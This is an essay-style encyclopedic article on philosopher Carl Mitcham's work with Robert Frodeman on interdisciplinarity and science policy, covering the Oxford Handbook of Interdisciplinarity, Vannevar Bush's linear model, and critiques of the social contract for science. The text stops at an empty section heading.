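# Carl Mitcham on Interdisciplinarity and Science Policy

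## Carl Mitcham and the background in science policy

Carl Mitcham (born 1941) is an American philosopher of technology and professor emeritus at the Colorado School of Mines, a public engineering university. Much of his later work concerns who should decide what scientists and engineers work on, and what philosophers could add to those decisions. He has written most of it with others, chiefly the philosopher Robert Frodeman. It includes *The Oxford Handbook of Interdisciplinarity* (2010), several essays on science policy and the humanities, and a proposal for guiding technology from inside the laboratory. The background to this work is the way the United States has paid for research since 1945.

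### Career and the 1994 book

Mitcham studied philosophy at the University of Colorado, took a doctorate at Fordham University, and began writing about technology when philosophers discussed it only occasionally. Paul Durbin (2006), in *Philosophy of Technology*, credits him more than anyone with turning those scattered efforts into organised study. Durbin is a friend and collaborator, so his praise may be slightly generous, but there is considerable support for it. In 1973 Mitcham and Robert Mackey published the first version of a bibliography of the subject. Mitcham then helped Durbin draw up the invitation list for a 1975 conference at the University of Delaware. The Society for Philosophy and Technology grew out of that conference. *About SPT* gives 1976 as the Society's founding year, and *SPT History* lists Mitcham first among the presidents, in 1981.

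Mitcham later directed the Science, Technology and Society programme at Pennsylvania State University, then moved to the School of Mines. From 1994 to 2000 he sat on a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that deals with the freedom and responsibility of scientists, according to his biography at c:o/re, a research centre in Aachen. He served on expert groups for the European Commission in 2009 and 2012. The Center for Science and Technology Policy Research at the University of Colorado lists him as a faculty affiliate who taught in its graduate certificate programme. Frodeman worked there in 2002–03.

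In his best-known book, *Thinking through Technology* (1994), Mitcham sorts philosophers of technology into two traditions. Philosophers in the engineering tradition, such as the nineteenth-century German writer Ernst Kapp, take technical work as the model for everything else people think and do. Those in the humanities tradition, such as Martin Heidegger and Lewis Mumford, treat technical work as one part of life and ask how the rest of life should limit it.

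The subtitle is *The Path between Engineering and Philosophy*, but according to Richard Deitrich's 1995 review, Mitcham gives up on several attempts to reconcile the two traditions and argues that the humanities come first. He argues this partly because engineers who turned to philosophy had to borrow from ethics and other humanities, and partly because the humanities take in more of human life than anyone could engineer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* notes that several of the "engineering" philosophers were hardly engineers, and Kapp was a philologist and historian. Still, there is a real gap between people who build things and people who criticise what gets built, and much of Mitcham's later work tries to get the two groups working together.

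Durbin also complains that Mitcham had written virtually nothing about the politics of technology. Mitcham was uneasy about the state of the field too. In *Notes Toward a Philosophy of Meta-Technology* (1995), he called the applied ethics of technology (medical ethics, engineering ethics, computer ethics and the like) "no mean achievement" but "ultimately marginal". In his view, ethicists worked at the edges of a technological project that went ahead without them. His turn to science policy, whether or not he meant it as an answer to critics like Durbin, took him closer to where people decide the direction of that project. He was still pursuing the point in October 2024, when he proposed for a workshop at c:o/re that ethics is becoming less and less adequate for thinking critically about engineering, and that political philosophers need to pay more attention to engineering.

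### Working across disciplines

A discipline is a branch of knowledge, such as chemistry or history, with its own methods, training, journals and standards of judgement. *Typologies of Interdisciplinarity* (Klein 2017) traces the usual names for work that crosses disciplines to a classification made for a 1970 conference of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Julie Thompson Klein, who edited the Handbook with Frodeman and Mitcham, distinguishes the kinds of work largely by how far the disciplines change one another.

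Suppose a chemist measures the metals in a polluted river's mud, an economist estimates what the fishery has lost, and a historian reads the records of the factories upstream. Their work is multidisciplinary if they put the three studies into one report without any of them having to work differently.

The work becomes interdisciplinary when the studies start to depend on each other. If the historian finds that a tannery dumped chromium into the river until 1962, the chemist knows which layer of sediment to look for. The layers then help the economist decide which losses to attribute to the tannery and which to the farms that came later. Each adjusts their study to fit the others, and the three reach a joint answer. Most writers treat this integration as the test of interdisciplinary work, though Klein adds that scholars whose main aim is to criticise existing knowledge dispute that test.

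Transdisciplinary work brings in the residents, as people who help to produce the knowledge. They know which stretch stinks after rain and which fish end up on the table. They may also want to know whether their children can safely eat the catch, and that is a different question from whether the water meets a legal limit. So they have a say in what the study is about and in what would count as a useful answer. (Some writers also use the word for a grand theory that takes in several disciplines, but in debates about policy the first sense matters more.)

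Working in a team does not by itself make research interdisciplinary. A large team can divide up a problem and never combine the results, and one person who knows both chemistry and history can integrate them alone. Klein also reports a complaint from the historian Harvey Graff, who finds the "endless typologies" unhelpful. She replies that Graff himself relies on the difference between multidisciplinary and interdisciplinary work. That seems right, and the difference matters in practice, because a town council that receives three separate chapters may still not know who should pay for the clean-up.

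### The two halves of science policy

Policy for science includes whether a government should fund river chemistry or particle physics, and what rules researchers must follow. Science for policy includes whether officials should use the chemist's results to limit what factories discharge, and how they should act when the results are uncertain. In *Knowledge and Action*, Harvey Brooks (1973) described the first as the problem of how to organise the search for knowledge to get the most scientific progress for a given investment, and the second as the problem of how to connect knowledge to what policymakers and others need in order to act.

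The two halves of science policy are easier to separate in theory than in practice. An agency that wants to regulate a chemical nobody has studied must first find money to study it. What researchers chose to study ten years ago also limits what officials can know today. Some definitions nevertheless cover only the first half. For instance, M. Anthony Mills's *Recovering Science Policy* (2024) defines science policy as the question of how, and how far, government should fund, conduct or direct research.

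### Vannevar Bush and the linear model

American science policy after the Second World War rested on an argument by Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. In *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the president, Bush argued that the government should support research in peacetime, especially basic research, and that benefits to society would follow.

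Donald Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, finds two canons in Bush's report. The first defines basic research as the search for general laws of nature, carried out without thought of practical ends. Bush warned that if people mix pure and applied research, the applied will drive out the pure. The second canon is that basic research sets the pace for technology, because new products and cures depend on basic knowledge and will eventually stop appearing without more of it. Bush wrote that a nation that leaves this work to others "will be slow in its industrial progress" (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025). On this view, the government should pay for basic research and give scientists the freedom to follow it where it goes.

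Together, the two canons form what people now call the linear model, in which basic research leads to applied research, which leads to new products and treatments that benefit society. In this model, basic researchers don't need to know what will come of their work. Some cases fit. For example, physicists were measuring how atomic nuclei respond to magnetic fields decades before anyone built a hospital scanner on the same principle.

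Bush had political reasons as well as economic ones. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia and other reformers wanted the government to plan research for public purposes. Bush had run a government research bureaucracy himself, and according to Mills he doubted that anyone could plan science rationally and feared that trying would damage its freedom. He wanted scientific institutions to govern science again. After years of argument, Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950. Carnegie Science, which Bush led until 1955, describes the pattern that followed as one in which public money, awarded on merit, paid for research by independent institutions. Mills reports that federal research funding more than quadrupled as a share of the federal budget between 1946 and 1970. Later writers called this arrangement a social contract for science, under which society funds scientists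 and leaves them independent in return for eventual benefits.

### Why critics in the 1990s wanted something else

For four decades, competition with the Soviet Union gave Congress a reason to fund research. When the Cold War ended, people began to ask what else the research was good for. Topi Heikkerö (2005), reviewing *Toward a Philosophy of Science Policy*, a collection that Frodeman and Mitcham edited, names health and the environment as the strongest candidates. Neither fits comfortably with the linear model, which assumes that benefits follow from knowledge. Heikkerö observes that governments had by then spent billions on climate research, and that the research had done nothing to prevent climate change. This is a little hard on the researchers, who could not cut emissions by themselves, but it is a fair criticism of the model, because the benefit depended on decisions made outside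 the laboratory.

Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly found a puzzle in Bush's reasoning in their 1998 article *Beyond Basic and Applied*. As Frodeman and Britt Holbrook restate it in *Policy Dimensions of NSF's Criterion 2*, society wants the useful results of science and does not care about science for its own sake, yet on Bush's account it will get those results only if it pays for research that does not aim at them. This is a paradox and not a contradiction, since some good things do come mainly to people who are looking for something else. But if a research programme produces nothing useful for twenty years, a defender of the model can always tell the public that the benefits are on their way.

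Stokes objected that if understanding and usefulness lie at opposite ends of the line, a scientist who moves towards one must move away from the other. Louis Pasteur moved towards both. He worked on practical problems such as spoiled wine and beer, and in doing so helped to found microbiology. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) Stokes therefore replaced the line with a grid based on whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a use in view. Pasteur's work does both. Influence also runs backwards along the line, from technology to science. Nobody saw the moons of Jupiter until spectacle-makers had invented the telescope. Mitcham wrote in his 1995 paper that science depends on technology as much as technology is supposed to depend on science.

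Politicians of both parties had grown impatient too. The Democratic senator Barbara Mikulski and the Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich each argued for more "strategic" research. In 1993 Congress passed a law that pressed federal agencies to show results for their money, and in 1997 the NSF began judging proposals by two new questions, one about intellectual merit and the other about broader impacts, meaning benefits to society. Many scientists disliked the second question because they found it vague or irrelevant. Many also said that nobody can predict the usefulness of basic research, which is more or less what two generations of them had learned from Bush. Frodeman and Holbrook report that 69% of reviewers addressed the question in 2001 and 92% in 2004, but scientists evidently still disagreed about what an answer should include, and the NSF's outside advisers kept complaining that the question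 received uneven attention.

The model has survived these criticisms. Mills sees a version of it behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, an American law to support semiconductor manufacturing and research. In this version, science is raw material for a "pipeline" of innovation. Mills dislikes that picture and argues, as Bush might have, that science has its own standards and goals, which are worth protecting for their own sake. Mills still accepts democratic deliberation about research that raises ethical problems or could harm people, such as human cloning and work on dangerous pathogens.

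Mitcham and Frodeman want for science in general what Mills allows for special cases. Frodeman and Mitcham's *Beyond the Social Contract Myth* (2000), an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that scientists are citizens and should work out with other citizens what research is good for. This would be part of a wider discussion of the common good, the good that people share and have to deliberate about together. Science is one part of that good and must sometimes give way to other parts. Scientists cannot keep values out of research by sticking to the facts, because values already enter through the choice of questions and the reading of data. Mitcham, with several co-authors, has also argued that philosophers and other humanities scholars should join these discussions where people make the decisions: in universities, in government agencies and, under a later proposal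 called midstream modulation, in the laboratory while the research is still going on.

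## The Oxford Handbook of Interdisciplinarity

In 2001–02 Frodeman came to the Colorado School of Mines as a visiting professor, and he and Mitcham started a project there called New Directions in the Earth Sciences and the Humanities. They wanted scientists and humanities scholars to work together on environmental problems. Klein and the philosopher Nancy Tuana soon joined them. Over most of a decade the project grew into *The Oxford Handbook of Interdisciplinarity* (2010), edited by Frodeman, Klein and Mitcham. The editors tell this history in the preface.

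### From water projects to a handbook

The organisers invited teams to propose projects about water. They received 31 proposals and chose six. Each team got $10,000, on condition that it raised the same sum elsewhere. Over the next few years the project brought in several hundred thousand dollars, most notably from the NSF.

The six teams also met regularly to compare experiences. Their first workshop, in spring 2002, was at Biosphere 2, the sealed complex in Arizona where eight people had tried in the early 1990s to live cut off from the outside world. The editors call Biosphere 2 a failed interdisciplinary experiment. After hearing what had gone wrong there, they felt that someone should write a general account of interdisciplinary research. A second workshop, in Colorado, included a trip to the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant.

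Frodeman moved to the University of North Texas in 2004, and the project widened to include science, the humanities and policy in general. That summer the NSF funded a workshop in St Petersburg on the city's water. In March 2006, seven months after Hurricane Katrina, the NSF funded another in New Orleans, where researchers looked at how knowledge had failed to pass from the people who produced it to those who needed it. Around this time the editors approached Oxford University Press. Klein pressed for closer links with European scholars of transdisciplinarity, and a meeting in Germany followed.

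Frodeman was editor-in-chief of the book, with Klein and Mitcham as associate editors. It has 37 chapters in five parts. Part 1 covers the history and theory of how people divide up knowledge, and Part 2 covers interdisciplinary work inside existing disciplines, from physics to religious studies. Part 3 is about fields that developed between disciplines, such as cognitive science. Part 4 is about universities, including peer review, teaching and careers, and Part 5 is about problems that start outside the university, such as public health and risk.

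The editors told the publisher that they wanted "to introduce a greater degree of order into the field" and to write "a basic reference for all future attempts at interdisciplinarity". In their advance announcement of the *Oxford Handbook of Interdisciplinarity*, they used the word "bible" and complained of a cycle that had lasted sixty years. Somebody announces that the world needs interdisciplinary work, enthusiasts who don't know the history reinvent it, get part of the way and give up, and then somebody announces the need again. A reference book that records earlier failures is a sensible response.

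The editors also promised a set of best practices. Frodeman is more cautious in his *Introduction*, where he writes that there will never be a single interdisciplinary method and that experienced people can offer only "hints and rules of thumb". He also admits that the handbook has gaps, including a planned chapter on economics that never arrived.

Neil Baldwin, an early reader, called the book "seminal and inspirational" in *Where is 'interdisciplinarity'?* and thought everyone in higher education should read it. Roberto Pacheco replaced Mitcham as associate editor for the second edition (Frodeman, Klein and Pacheco, *The Oxford Handbook of Interdisciplinarity*, 2017), but Mitcham remained a contributor.

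### Broad, deep and critical

In *New Directions in Interdisciplinarity: Broad, Deep, and Critical* (2007), Frodeman and Mitcham had already described the kind of work they wanted. They say Aristotle set Western knowledge on the path to separate disciplines, and ask whether his way of organising it still suits the age of Google. They suggest that an approach less bound by disciplines and closer to Plato's might do better. In the *Republic*, Socrates and his friends move from old age to justice to geometry in a single conversation.

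Interdisciplinary work is narrow when chemists work with chemical engineers, who share much of their training, and broad when natural scientists work with social scientists or humanities scholars. Frodeman and Mitcham picture this breadth as a horizontal axis across the university. They add a vertical axis from academic research to the rest of life, where researchers talk with governments, businesses and the public. "Deep" seems to refer to this vertical axis. In the example of the polluted river, the chemist's work with the historian is on the horizontal axis, and their work with the residents is on the vertical one. A project can do well on one axis and badly on the other. For example, a chemist and a philosopher might work together but write only for academic journals, while another chemist might work closely with the local anglers but never speak to a philosopher.

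"Critical" means that researchers should also question how society produces knowledge and what the knowledge is for. Frodeman takes this further in the Handbook. He writes that most people think of knowledge as they do money, and believe they can never have enough. He asks whether Aristotle's idea of the mean, that virtue lies between too much and too little, should also apply to knowledge. His example is climate research, on which the United States was spending two billion dollars a year although, he thought, scientists were unlikely to add much to the finding that human activity was almost certainly changing the climate. The example is weaker now, because climate scientists have since learned a good deal about local sea levels and how warming affects particular heatwaves, both of which a town can use when deciding where to build, but the general question is still fair. Frodeman wants philosophers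 to answer it by working on projects with engineers, officials and community groups, rather than by founding another specialism with its own journals.

### Ethics between the disciplines

Mitcham wrote the Handbook's chapter on ethics with Anne Balsamo, a scholar of culture and technology. They define ethics as systematic, critical reflection on human action, which aims to understand and improve how people behave. They argue that no single discipline can contain ethics because it connects knowing with doing.

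They support this with a history in which ethics mediates between parts of life that people had come to see as separate. It takes five forms:

- For Greek, Hindu and Daoist thinkers, good conduct fitted human beings into the order of the cosmos.
- For Confucians, ritual joined each person to society, including its past generations.
- Jewish, Christian and Muslim thinkers used ethics to relate reason to revelation, though they disagreed about how. Thomas Aquinas added faith, hope and love to the ancient virtues, whereas Augustine thought the ancient virtues were only "shining vices".
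- From the Enlightenment onwards, ethics mediated between science and society. Some writers defended the freedom of science because of its benefits, which is more or less the social contract that Frodeman and Mitcham had attacked in 2000. Romantic critics wanted to protect people from science.
- Moral discipline can itself lead to insight, as in Buddhist meditation. Balsamo and Mitcham put the scientist's adherence to scientific method in the same group.

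On this view, the exception came in the twentieth century, when many philosophers confined themselves to analysing the meaning of moral words. New medical technology drew them back to practical questions. By then, judges and medical experts had written the Nuremberg Code after the Nazi experiments on prisoners. It requires the free consent of anyone who takes part in medical research.

Confucius had no disciplines to cross, and Balsamo and Mitcham admit that they are using the word "interdisciplinary" metaphorically. The more broadly they use it, the less the history can prove. If joining any two parts of life counts, ethics could hardly have failed to be interdisciplinary, and the same is true of cooking.

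Their more recent evidence is better. In 1973 the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional body in computing, adopted a code of ethics. It dealt mainly with competence and with not exaggerating one's abilities, and only the last of its five canons asked members to use their skills for human welfare. The revised code of 1992 put the duty to contribute to society and human well-being first. The drafting committee included a philosopher, Deborah Johnson, and two social scientists, Ronald Anderson and Judith Perrolle. If a profession lets outsiders help to write its rules, one would expect a change of roughly this kind. (Engineers in general were also putting public safety and welfare first by the 1990s, so the outsiders may not deserve all the credit.)

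Balsamo and Mitcham single out respect for privacy as a distinctive result of the mixture of disciplines, but computer professionals seem to have worked out much of the principle without the philosophers. Under the 1973 code, members were already supposed to collect as little personal data as possible, keep it secure and dispose of it after use. Balsamo and Mitcham date the collaboration between philosophers and computer professionals that produced the term "computer ethics" to 1978. The 1992 code did go further, for example by requiring consent before anyone reuses personal information for a new purpose.

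The chapter is more original on the people who use knowledge. Academics produce knowledge as specialists, but everyone uses it as a generalist. A historian who visits the doctor makes sense of the diagnosis using school chemistry, a novel about a hospital, newspaper reports and television programmes. Balsamo and Mitcham think people do this well and easily, and that scholars have paid it too little attention. People surely do it easily, but whether they do it well is more doubtful, because a patient can combine a novel and a newspaper into a thoroughly mistaken view of a drug. Still, the patient knows things the doctor needs to know, such as which side effects would be unbearable.

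They therefore hold that experts should educate the public about their work and, when appropriate, involve the public in technical decisions. They compare this to the demand for no taxation without representation, arguing that research and invention affect citizens' lives more than tax policy does. A defender of the present system could reply that citizens already have representatives, who vote on the NSF's budget. The comparison works better for technologies that companies develop with their own money, because nobody votes on those.

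### Five virtues for shift work

In the last part of the chapter Balsamo and Mitcham turn from the place of interdisciplinarity in ethics to the ethics of interdisciplinary work. They call such work "shift work", because people who do it keep shifting from one way of thinking to another. They object to teams in which scientists study the conditions, engineers design the equipment and humanities scholars are left to criticise. Everyone should expect both to contribute and to learn, and they recommend five virtues:

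- Intellectual generosity means acknowledging what other people contribute, in conversation as well as in citations.
- Intellectual confidence means believing that one has something important to offer, and being accountable for its quality.
- Intellectual humility means recognising that one's knowledge is partial, and being able to admit it.
- Intellectual flexibility means being able to change one's perspective after learning from others.
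- Intellectual integrity means taking part responsibly, so that colleagues come to trust one another.

This is good advice, but very little of it follows from the history. Aquinas could relate reason to revelation alone, without needing to be generous to colleagues. Balsamo and Mitcham acknowledge that one may not be able to derive values from facts, but say that facts can prompt people to think about values. The virtues rest on the idea of shift work, which supports some of them better than others. Someone who moves between ways of thinking plainly needs flexibility and humility, but generosity, confidence and integrity would be just as welcome among chemists working together. In the second edition, Mitcham wrote the ethics chapter with Nan Wang, and Balsamo wrote a sidebar on the ethics of interdisciplinary research, so the two subjects can evidently be treated separately.

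In proposing their five virtues, Balsamo and Mitcham assume that more effective interdisciplinary work is a good thing, but they end by raising the larger question of whether knowledge and innovation could overwhelm people. They don't answer it, and the virtues don't help, because a generous and humble team may still spend ten years producing knowledge that nobody needs.

### Sarewitz against holism

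The Handbook also contains Daniel Sarewitz's chapter "Against holism", which strongly attacks the hopes that many people have for interdisciplinary research. Sarewitz uses "holism" to mean research on complex systems, such as ecosystems and economies, that nobody can understand by studying the parts in isolation. Such research must be interdisciplinary, and Sarewitz asks whether it helps people to act.

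Narrow research often leads to technologies that work. A polio vaccine protects people wherever they live. In 2007 and 2008, American airlines made 22 million scheduled flights without a fatal crash. Sarewitz finds little sign that holistic research leads to better decisions, as it is supposed to. Ecologists published about 160,000 papers between 1970 and 2005, but he doubts that people are any better at preventing ecosystem decline. Earth scientists had known for decades that a major hurricane would hit New Orleans, but this knowledge made little difference when Katrina came.

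His explanation is that nobody can study the whole of anything, so researchers have to choose a boundary, and their choice depends on what they care about. With genetically modified crops, for example, one group may study how genes spread through an ecosystem and another may study how to feed a growing population. Even if both do excellent work, a government cannot settle whether to allow the crops by combining their results. "Claims of holistic expertise are always political claims," he writes. Air travel is different because almost everyone wants the same thing from it, and because failures are obvious and terrible enough to keep people careful.

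The evidence from ecosystems is weaker than it looks. Population and consumption grew a great deal after 1970, and ecosystems might have declined faster if nobody had studied them. Sarewitz himself grants that people have abandoned some bad practices, such as putting out every forest fire. The ozone layer is also a fair counterexample, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that atmospheric scientists had found to be destroying it. (He could answer that few people had strong reasons to keep those chemicals.)

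Sarewitz's point about boundaries is harder to answer, but it partly supports Mitcham. If researchers' values shape what they study, that is a good reason to let the people who will live with the results help choose the question. He would probably reply that the residents also disagree with one another, and that only slow and frustrating politics can bring their values closer together. That seems right, and Mitcham can accept it, since he already wants citizens to deliberate about the common good.

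Balsamo and Mitcham suggest that readers test the five virtues they list against other chapters, and Sarewitz's is a good test. His model of an expert is George Orwell, who was humble and also told readers exactly where he stood. Humility is one of the five virtues, but none of them requires researchers to declare their own values, unless one reads a lot into "integrity". The team at the polluted river could be generous, flexible and conscientious without ever mentioning that it had counted the fishery's losses and left out the jobs at the tannery.

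### Are disciplines really closed?

Jerry Jacobs, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the case for interdisciplinarity wrongly assumes that disciplines are sealed silos. In *The Role of Disciplines in Interdisciplinary Exchange* (2017), which summarises his book *In Defense of Disciplines*, he argues that ideas pass between disciplines quickly. Education researchers, for instance, soon cite prominent work in psychology and sociology. Leading research universities already have more research centres than departments, and many of these centres are interdisciplinary. Interdisciplinary research is often as specialised as any other, and successful new fields acquire departments and degrees and become disciplines themselves. Jacobs also warns that organising a university along interdisciplinary lines would give deans and presidents more power.

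The Handbook's editors can accept much of this. Frodeman calls disciplines the precondition for interdisciplinary work and himself worries that new fields will harden into specialisms. The second edition has no chapter by Sarewitz, but it has a sidebar by Jacobs on why universities need disciplines.

But Jacobs's evidence has limits. The historian Harvey Graff points out that citations show that ideas travelled, but not what anyone did with them. William Sewell (2017), in *Institutions and Lived Experience in the Study of Interdisciplinarity*, accepts that disciplines borrow freely but adds that they also control who gets hired. He tells his graduate students, "Disciplines discipline; they're not called disciplines for nothing." Balsamo and Mitcham similarly complain that philosophy departments seldom accept specialists in applied ethics as equals. They give no figures, but a young philosopher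 who needs a permanent job might reasonably avoid the field. Jacobs's evidence also concerns exchanges among academics, so it is of little use in judging the vertical axis, including whether a town council gets an answer it can use.

Graff has spent his career in interdisciplinary work and is scathing about much of the work called interdisciplinary. In *The Interdependence of Disciplinarity and Interdisciplinarity*, Graff (2017) complains of scholars who apply conclusions from cognitive science or evolutionary biology to almost any time or place without checking whether those conclusions are sound. He thinks universities oversell interdisciplinary research to raise money, and sometimes use it as a cover for cutting staff. He still endorses interdisciplinary research when researchers learn at least the basics of each field and start from a real question.

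His history also bears on the Handbook's promise of best practices. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), Graff notes that scientists built the atomic bomb under wartime military organisation, that Watson and Crick worked together rather informally on DNA, and that many separate laboratories coordinated closely to map the human genome. These projects don't seem to share any single practice that a new team should copy. Frodeman's rules of thumb seem more realistic than best practices.

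Graff says that he does not take transdisciplinarity seriously as a category, and that people who call it "beyond interdisciplinarity" rarely know the history of either word. His criticism of the vocabulary is fair, but it doesn't weaken the case for including people from outside the university, such as the residents by the river.

Sewell's main complaint is that Jacobs and Graff both look at institutions and so miss what interdisciplinary work does for the people in it. By his reading, only two or three of the twelve fields in Graff's *Undisciplining Knowledge* succeed by Graff's strict standard. Sewell thinks the value often lies in small, short-lived groups. When sociologists and anthropologists argue about what counts as evidence, both have to reconsider how they know what they know. He relies mostly on his own experience, but a survey of departments and journals would hardly detect this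 kind of benefit. New Directions, with its six small teams and travelling workshops, was much like what he has in mind. It would be easier to judge if the editors had reported what the teams found out about water, but their preface describes the money and the meetings instead.

### Has the idea become tame?

In *Philosophy of Interdisciplinarity*, the German philosopher Jan Schmidt (2022) argues that interdisciplinarity has become "trendy, tame, and toothless". When Erich Jantsch brought the term to a wide audience in the early 1970s, it carried a criticism of science and technology for helping to damage the environment. Now, Schmidt says, people increasingly use it for any applied research, including research that helps to commercialise universities.

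He calls the tame version of interdisciplinarity instrumentalist, because researchers accept someone else's goal and look for ways to reach it. For example, if they are asked to reduce traffic jams, they design a bigger road, but then more people drive and the jams come back. Researchers who took what he calls a critical-reflexive approach would also ask why people travel as they do and how their own disciplines had helped create the problem.

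Parts of the Handbook fit Schmidt's description. He quotes one contributor, Wolfgang Krohn, who considers any research on real-world problems essentially interdisciplinary, a definition that would include the bigger road. Balsamo and Mitcham admit that their virtues are meant to make interdisciplinary work go well and leave aside whether people should do it, but they then raise that question. Frodeman insists that interdisciplinarity is only a means to a good life, and Schmidt cites him as an ally. Schmidt also treats instrumentalist work as a necessary first step, which is sensible because someone has to find out where the chromium is.

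Schmidt has since made the argument more exact. In *A Philosophical Framework for Inter- and Transdisciplinarity* (2024, online July 2025), he sorts interdisciplinary work by what the disciplines share: an object (as in nanoresearch), a theory (as in the study of complex systems), a method (as when engineers imitate designs found in nature), or a problem (as when researchers assess the effects of a new technology). Schmidt holds that the first three kinds are instrumentalist and that only work on problems has a critical form. If he is right, the critical interdisciplinarity that Frodeman and Mitcham called for in 2007 depends heavily on who chooses the problems, and governments and funding agencies choose many of them.

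## The case for philosophy and the humanities in science policy

Between 2000 and 2004 Frodeman and Mitcham wrote several essays arguing that scientists should not choose research problems by themselves. They began with the social contract for science, the usual defence of leaving the choice to scientists.

### Three objections to the contract

Frodeman and Mitcham think talk of a contract is better than treating scientists either as fully independent or as servants of the economy. But they have three objections to it.

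First, nobody ever made such a contract. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau imagined free individuals agreeing to limit their freedom for security, but there is no evidence that any society began that way, and scientists and governments never agreed terms either. David Guston (2000) points out in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, which appeared in the same issue, that Bush's 1945 report doesn't mention a social contract.

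This objection is weaker than it seems, because many contract theorists know that there was no contract and use the idea to test fairness, by asking whether people would have agreed to the terms. One can likewise ask whether taxpayers would have agreed to fund research for decades with so few conditions. Frodeman and Mitcham also say that political philosophers have largely rejected contract theory, which is hard to reconcile with the influence of John Rawls, who revived it in 1971.

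Their second objection is that contract theorists picture people as isolated individuals who owe each other nothing until they sign a contract. Frodeman and Mitcham prefer Aristotle's view that people are political animals, who get their language and much of their character from a community. Scientists therefore have obligations before anyone gives them a grant. Frodeman and Mitcham compare them to physicians, who must leave home on Christmas morning if a patient gets worse. Hospitals do arrange Christmas cover by contract, but people would think badly of an off-duty doctor who walked past someone having a heart attack, even if no contract required the doctor to help. Similarly, a chemist who finds chromium in a river should tell the people who eat the fish, even if no funder asked about it.

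The strongest objection is the third, that a contract between government and scientists covers only the research that government pays for. Frodeman and Mitcham use the example of human cloning. They want people to ask whether cloning is good, and not only whether its opponents' taxes should fund it. In 1996, for example, Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos but left private laboratories free to do it. On the contract view, a citizen who objects to destroying embryos has nothing more to complain about once her taxes no longer fund it, even though the destruction continues. Businesses now pay for most American research and development, so the contract leaves most of it out.

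### The common good and the duties of scientists

Frodeman and Mitcham would replace the contract with deliberation about the common good. They think science contributes more to that good than just health and wealth, and suggest that the sight of the Earth rising over the Moon may be a more lasting legacy of the moon landings than any technological spin-off.

On this view scientists have five duties. They should protect the integrity of research and treat experimental subjects with respect, and most scientists already accept these two duties. They should also tell the community about research they are considering, give it ways to help set the goals, and report results promptly in a form non-specialists can follow. Letting the community help set the goals is the demanding part, because a chemist may have to drop the question that would have made the better paper. Presenting finished results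 at a town meeting doesn't require any change to the study.

The Lewis and Clark expedition of 1803, which they present as the expression of a shared vision rather than a contract, is an awkward example. Thomas Jefferson stressed trade when he asked Congress for the $2,500 and science when he wrote to Meriwether Lewis. He told each of them about the benefits they cared about, which looks rather like the bargain that Bush later offered.

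### Guston's alternative

Guston also wants to retire the social contract, but he thinks it did exist, as a tacit understanding that broke down around 1980. He analyses it with principal–agent theory, which economists use for cases where one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) who knows more about it. A government that funds research may pick the wrong scientists, and it can't easily tell whether the ones it picked are working honestly and productively. For decades after the war, officials trusted scientists to police themselves and assumed that benefits would follow from basic research.

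This trust did not last. When Congress looked into scientific fraud, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, Philip Handler, testified that misconduct would never be a problem, because scientists dealt with it themselves. Further cases followed, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) eventually set up an office to oversee investigations. From 1980, new laws also let universities own and license inventions they had made with public money, which gave researchers a financial reason to produce something useful. Guston calls this mixture of monitoring and incentives "collaborative assurance". It depends on what he calls boundary organisations, in which scientists work with lawyers, officials and other non-scientists.

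Guston's approach has the advantage that people can use much of it without agreeing about the good life. An investigator can find out whether a biologist invented data without asking what biology is for. But officials tend to measure what is easy to count, such as patents and royalties. A university that earns millions from a drug does well by that measure, even if most of the patients who need the drug can't afford it. Guston sees this problem and wants a wider idea of productivity, including goals that have no price. He also wants the people who use research to help choose its problems. But somebody has to decide which goals count, which is the question that Frodeman and Mitcham started with. Each approach seems incomplete without the other, since an agency can't do much with the idea of the common good unless it has some procedure for pursuing it.

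### Disagreement about the good

One objection is that citizens disagree about the good, so "the common good" may come to mean whatever the winning side believes. A contract at least lets people with different values cooperate.

Frodeman and Mitcham reply only briefly that people can have "a reasonable discussion on the nature of the good life" without constantly appealing to scientific facts or to fundamentalist claims. They add that liberal societies already restrict experiments on human subjects for the sake of a good that overrides the knowledge such experiments might produce. The second point is better because it gives a case where people did reach agreement.

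Frodeman and Mitcham's example of cloning is less encouraging. The House of Representatives voted to ban human cloning in 2001 and again in 2003. Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies, but neither bill got through the Senate, where members disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Frodeman and Mitcham could answer that deliberation is worthwhile even when it ends in stalemate, because people find out what they disagree about. That is plausible, but it is a much more modest hope than reaching a shared vision of the good.

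### How much science is enough?

In *Argumentos para el equilibrio en la asignación de fondos públicos*, a Spanish article on balance in public funding, Mitcham and Frodeman (2002) applied the argument to the American budget. Congress was then doubling the budget of the NIH, and eminent scientists complained that physics and other fields were falling behind and wanted a more balanced portfolio. Mitcham and Frodeman replied that a portfolio made up only of sciences is not balanced. They argued that science is only a qualified good. Someone with a serious illness, for example, doesn't always need another blood test or scan, and may need some peace to take in the results so far.

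Mitcham and Frodeman take up a metaphor from Kai Lee, a writer on environmental policy, who compares science to a compass and democracy to a gyroscope that keeps the ship steady. They object that a compass shows whether the ship is on course but not where it should go. They add that democracy without supervision produces only the consensus of the most influential interests. They think the humanities and the arts should supply the reflection about where to go.

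Mitcham and Frodeman argue that social scientists are less suited to this job because they tend to treat values as economists treat consumers' preferences, as facts to describe and add up. A philosopher also asks whether a preference is a good one, and whether the person might change it after thinking about it. This contrast is a little unfair, since many social scientists study how people change their minds, but most of them would agree that it isn't their job to say which values are better.

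Mitcham and Frodeman suggest that the growth of science funding should perhaps slow down, or even stop for a while, to give people time to think. They don't want to cut science to fund poetry. This pause is their boldest practical proposal, but it is vague about who would do the thinking and how anyone would know when it was finished, and a pause in medical research could lead to deaths. They also report with approval a smaller suggestion, which seems easier to defend. After Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, someone proposed, without success, that the helicopters carrying scientists to the volcano should also take artists and poets, who could help the public understand what had happened.

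### Humanities for policy, and a policy for the humanities

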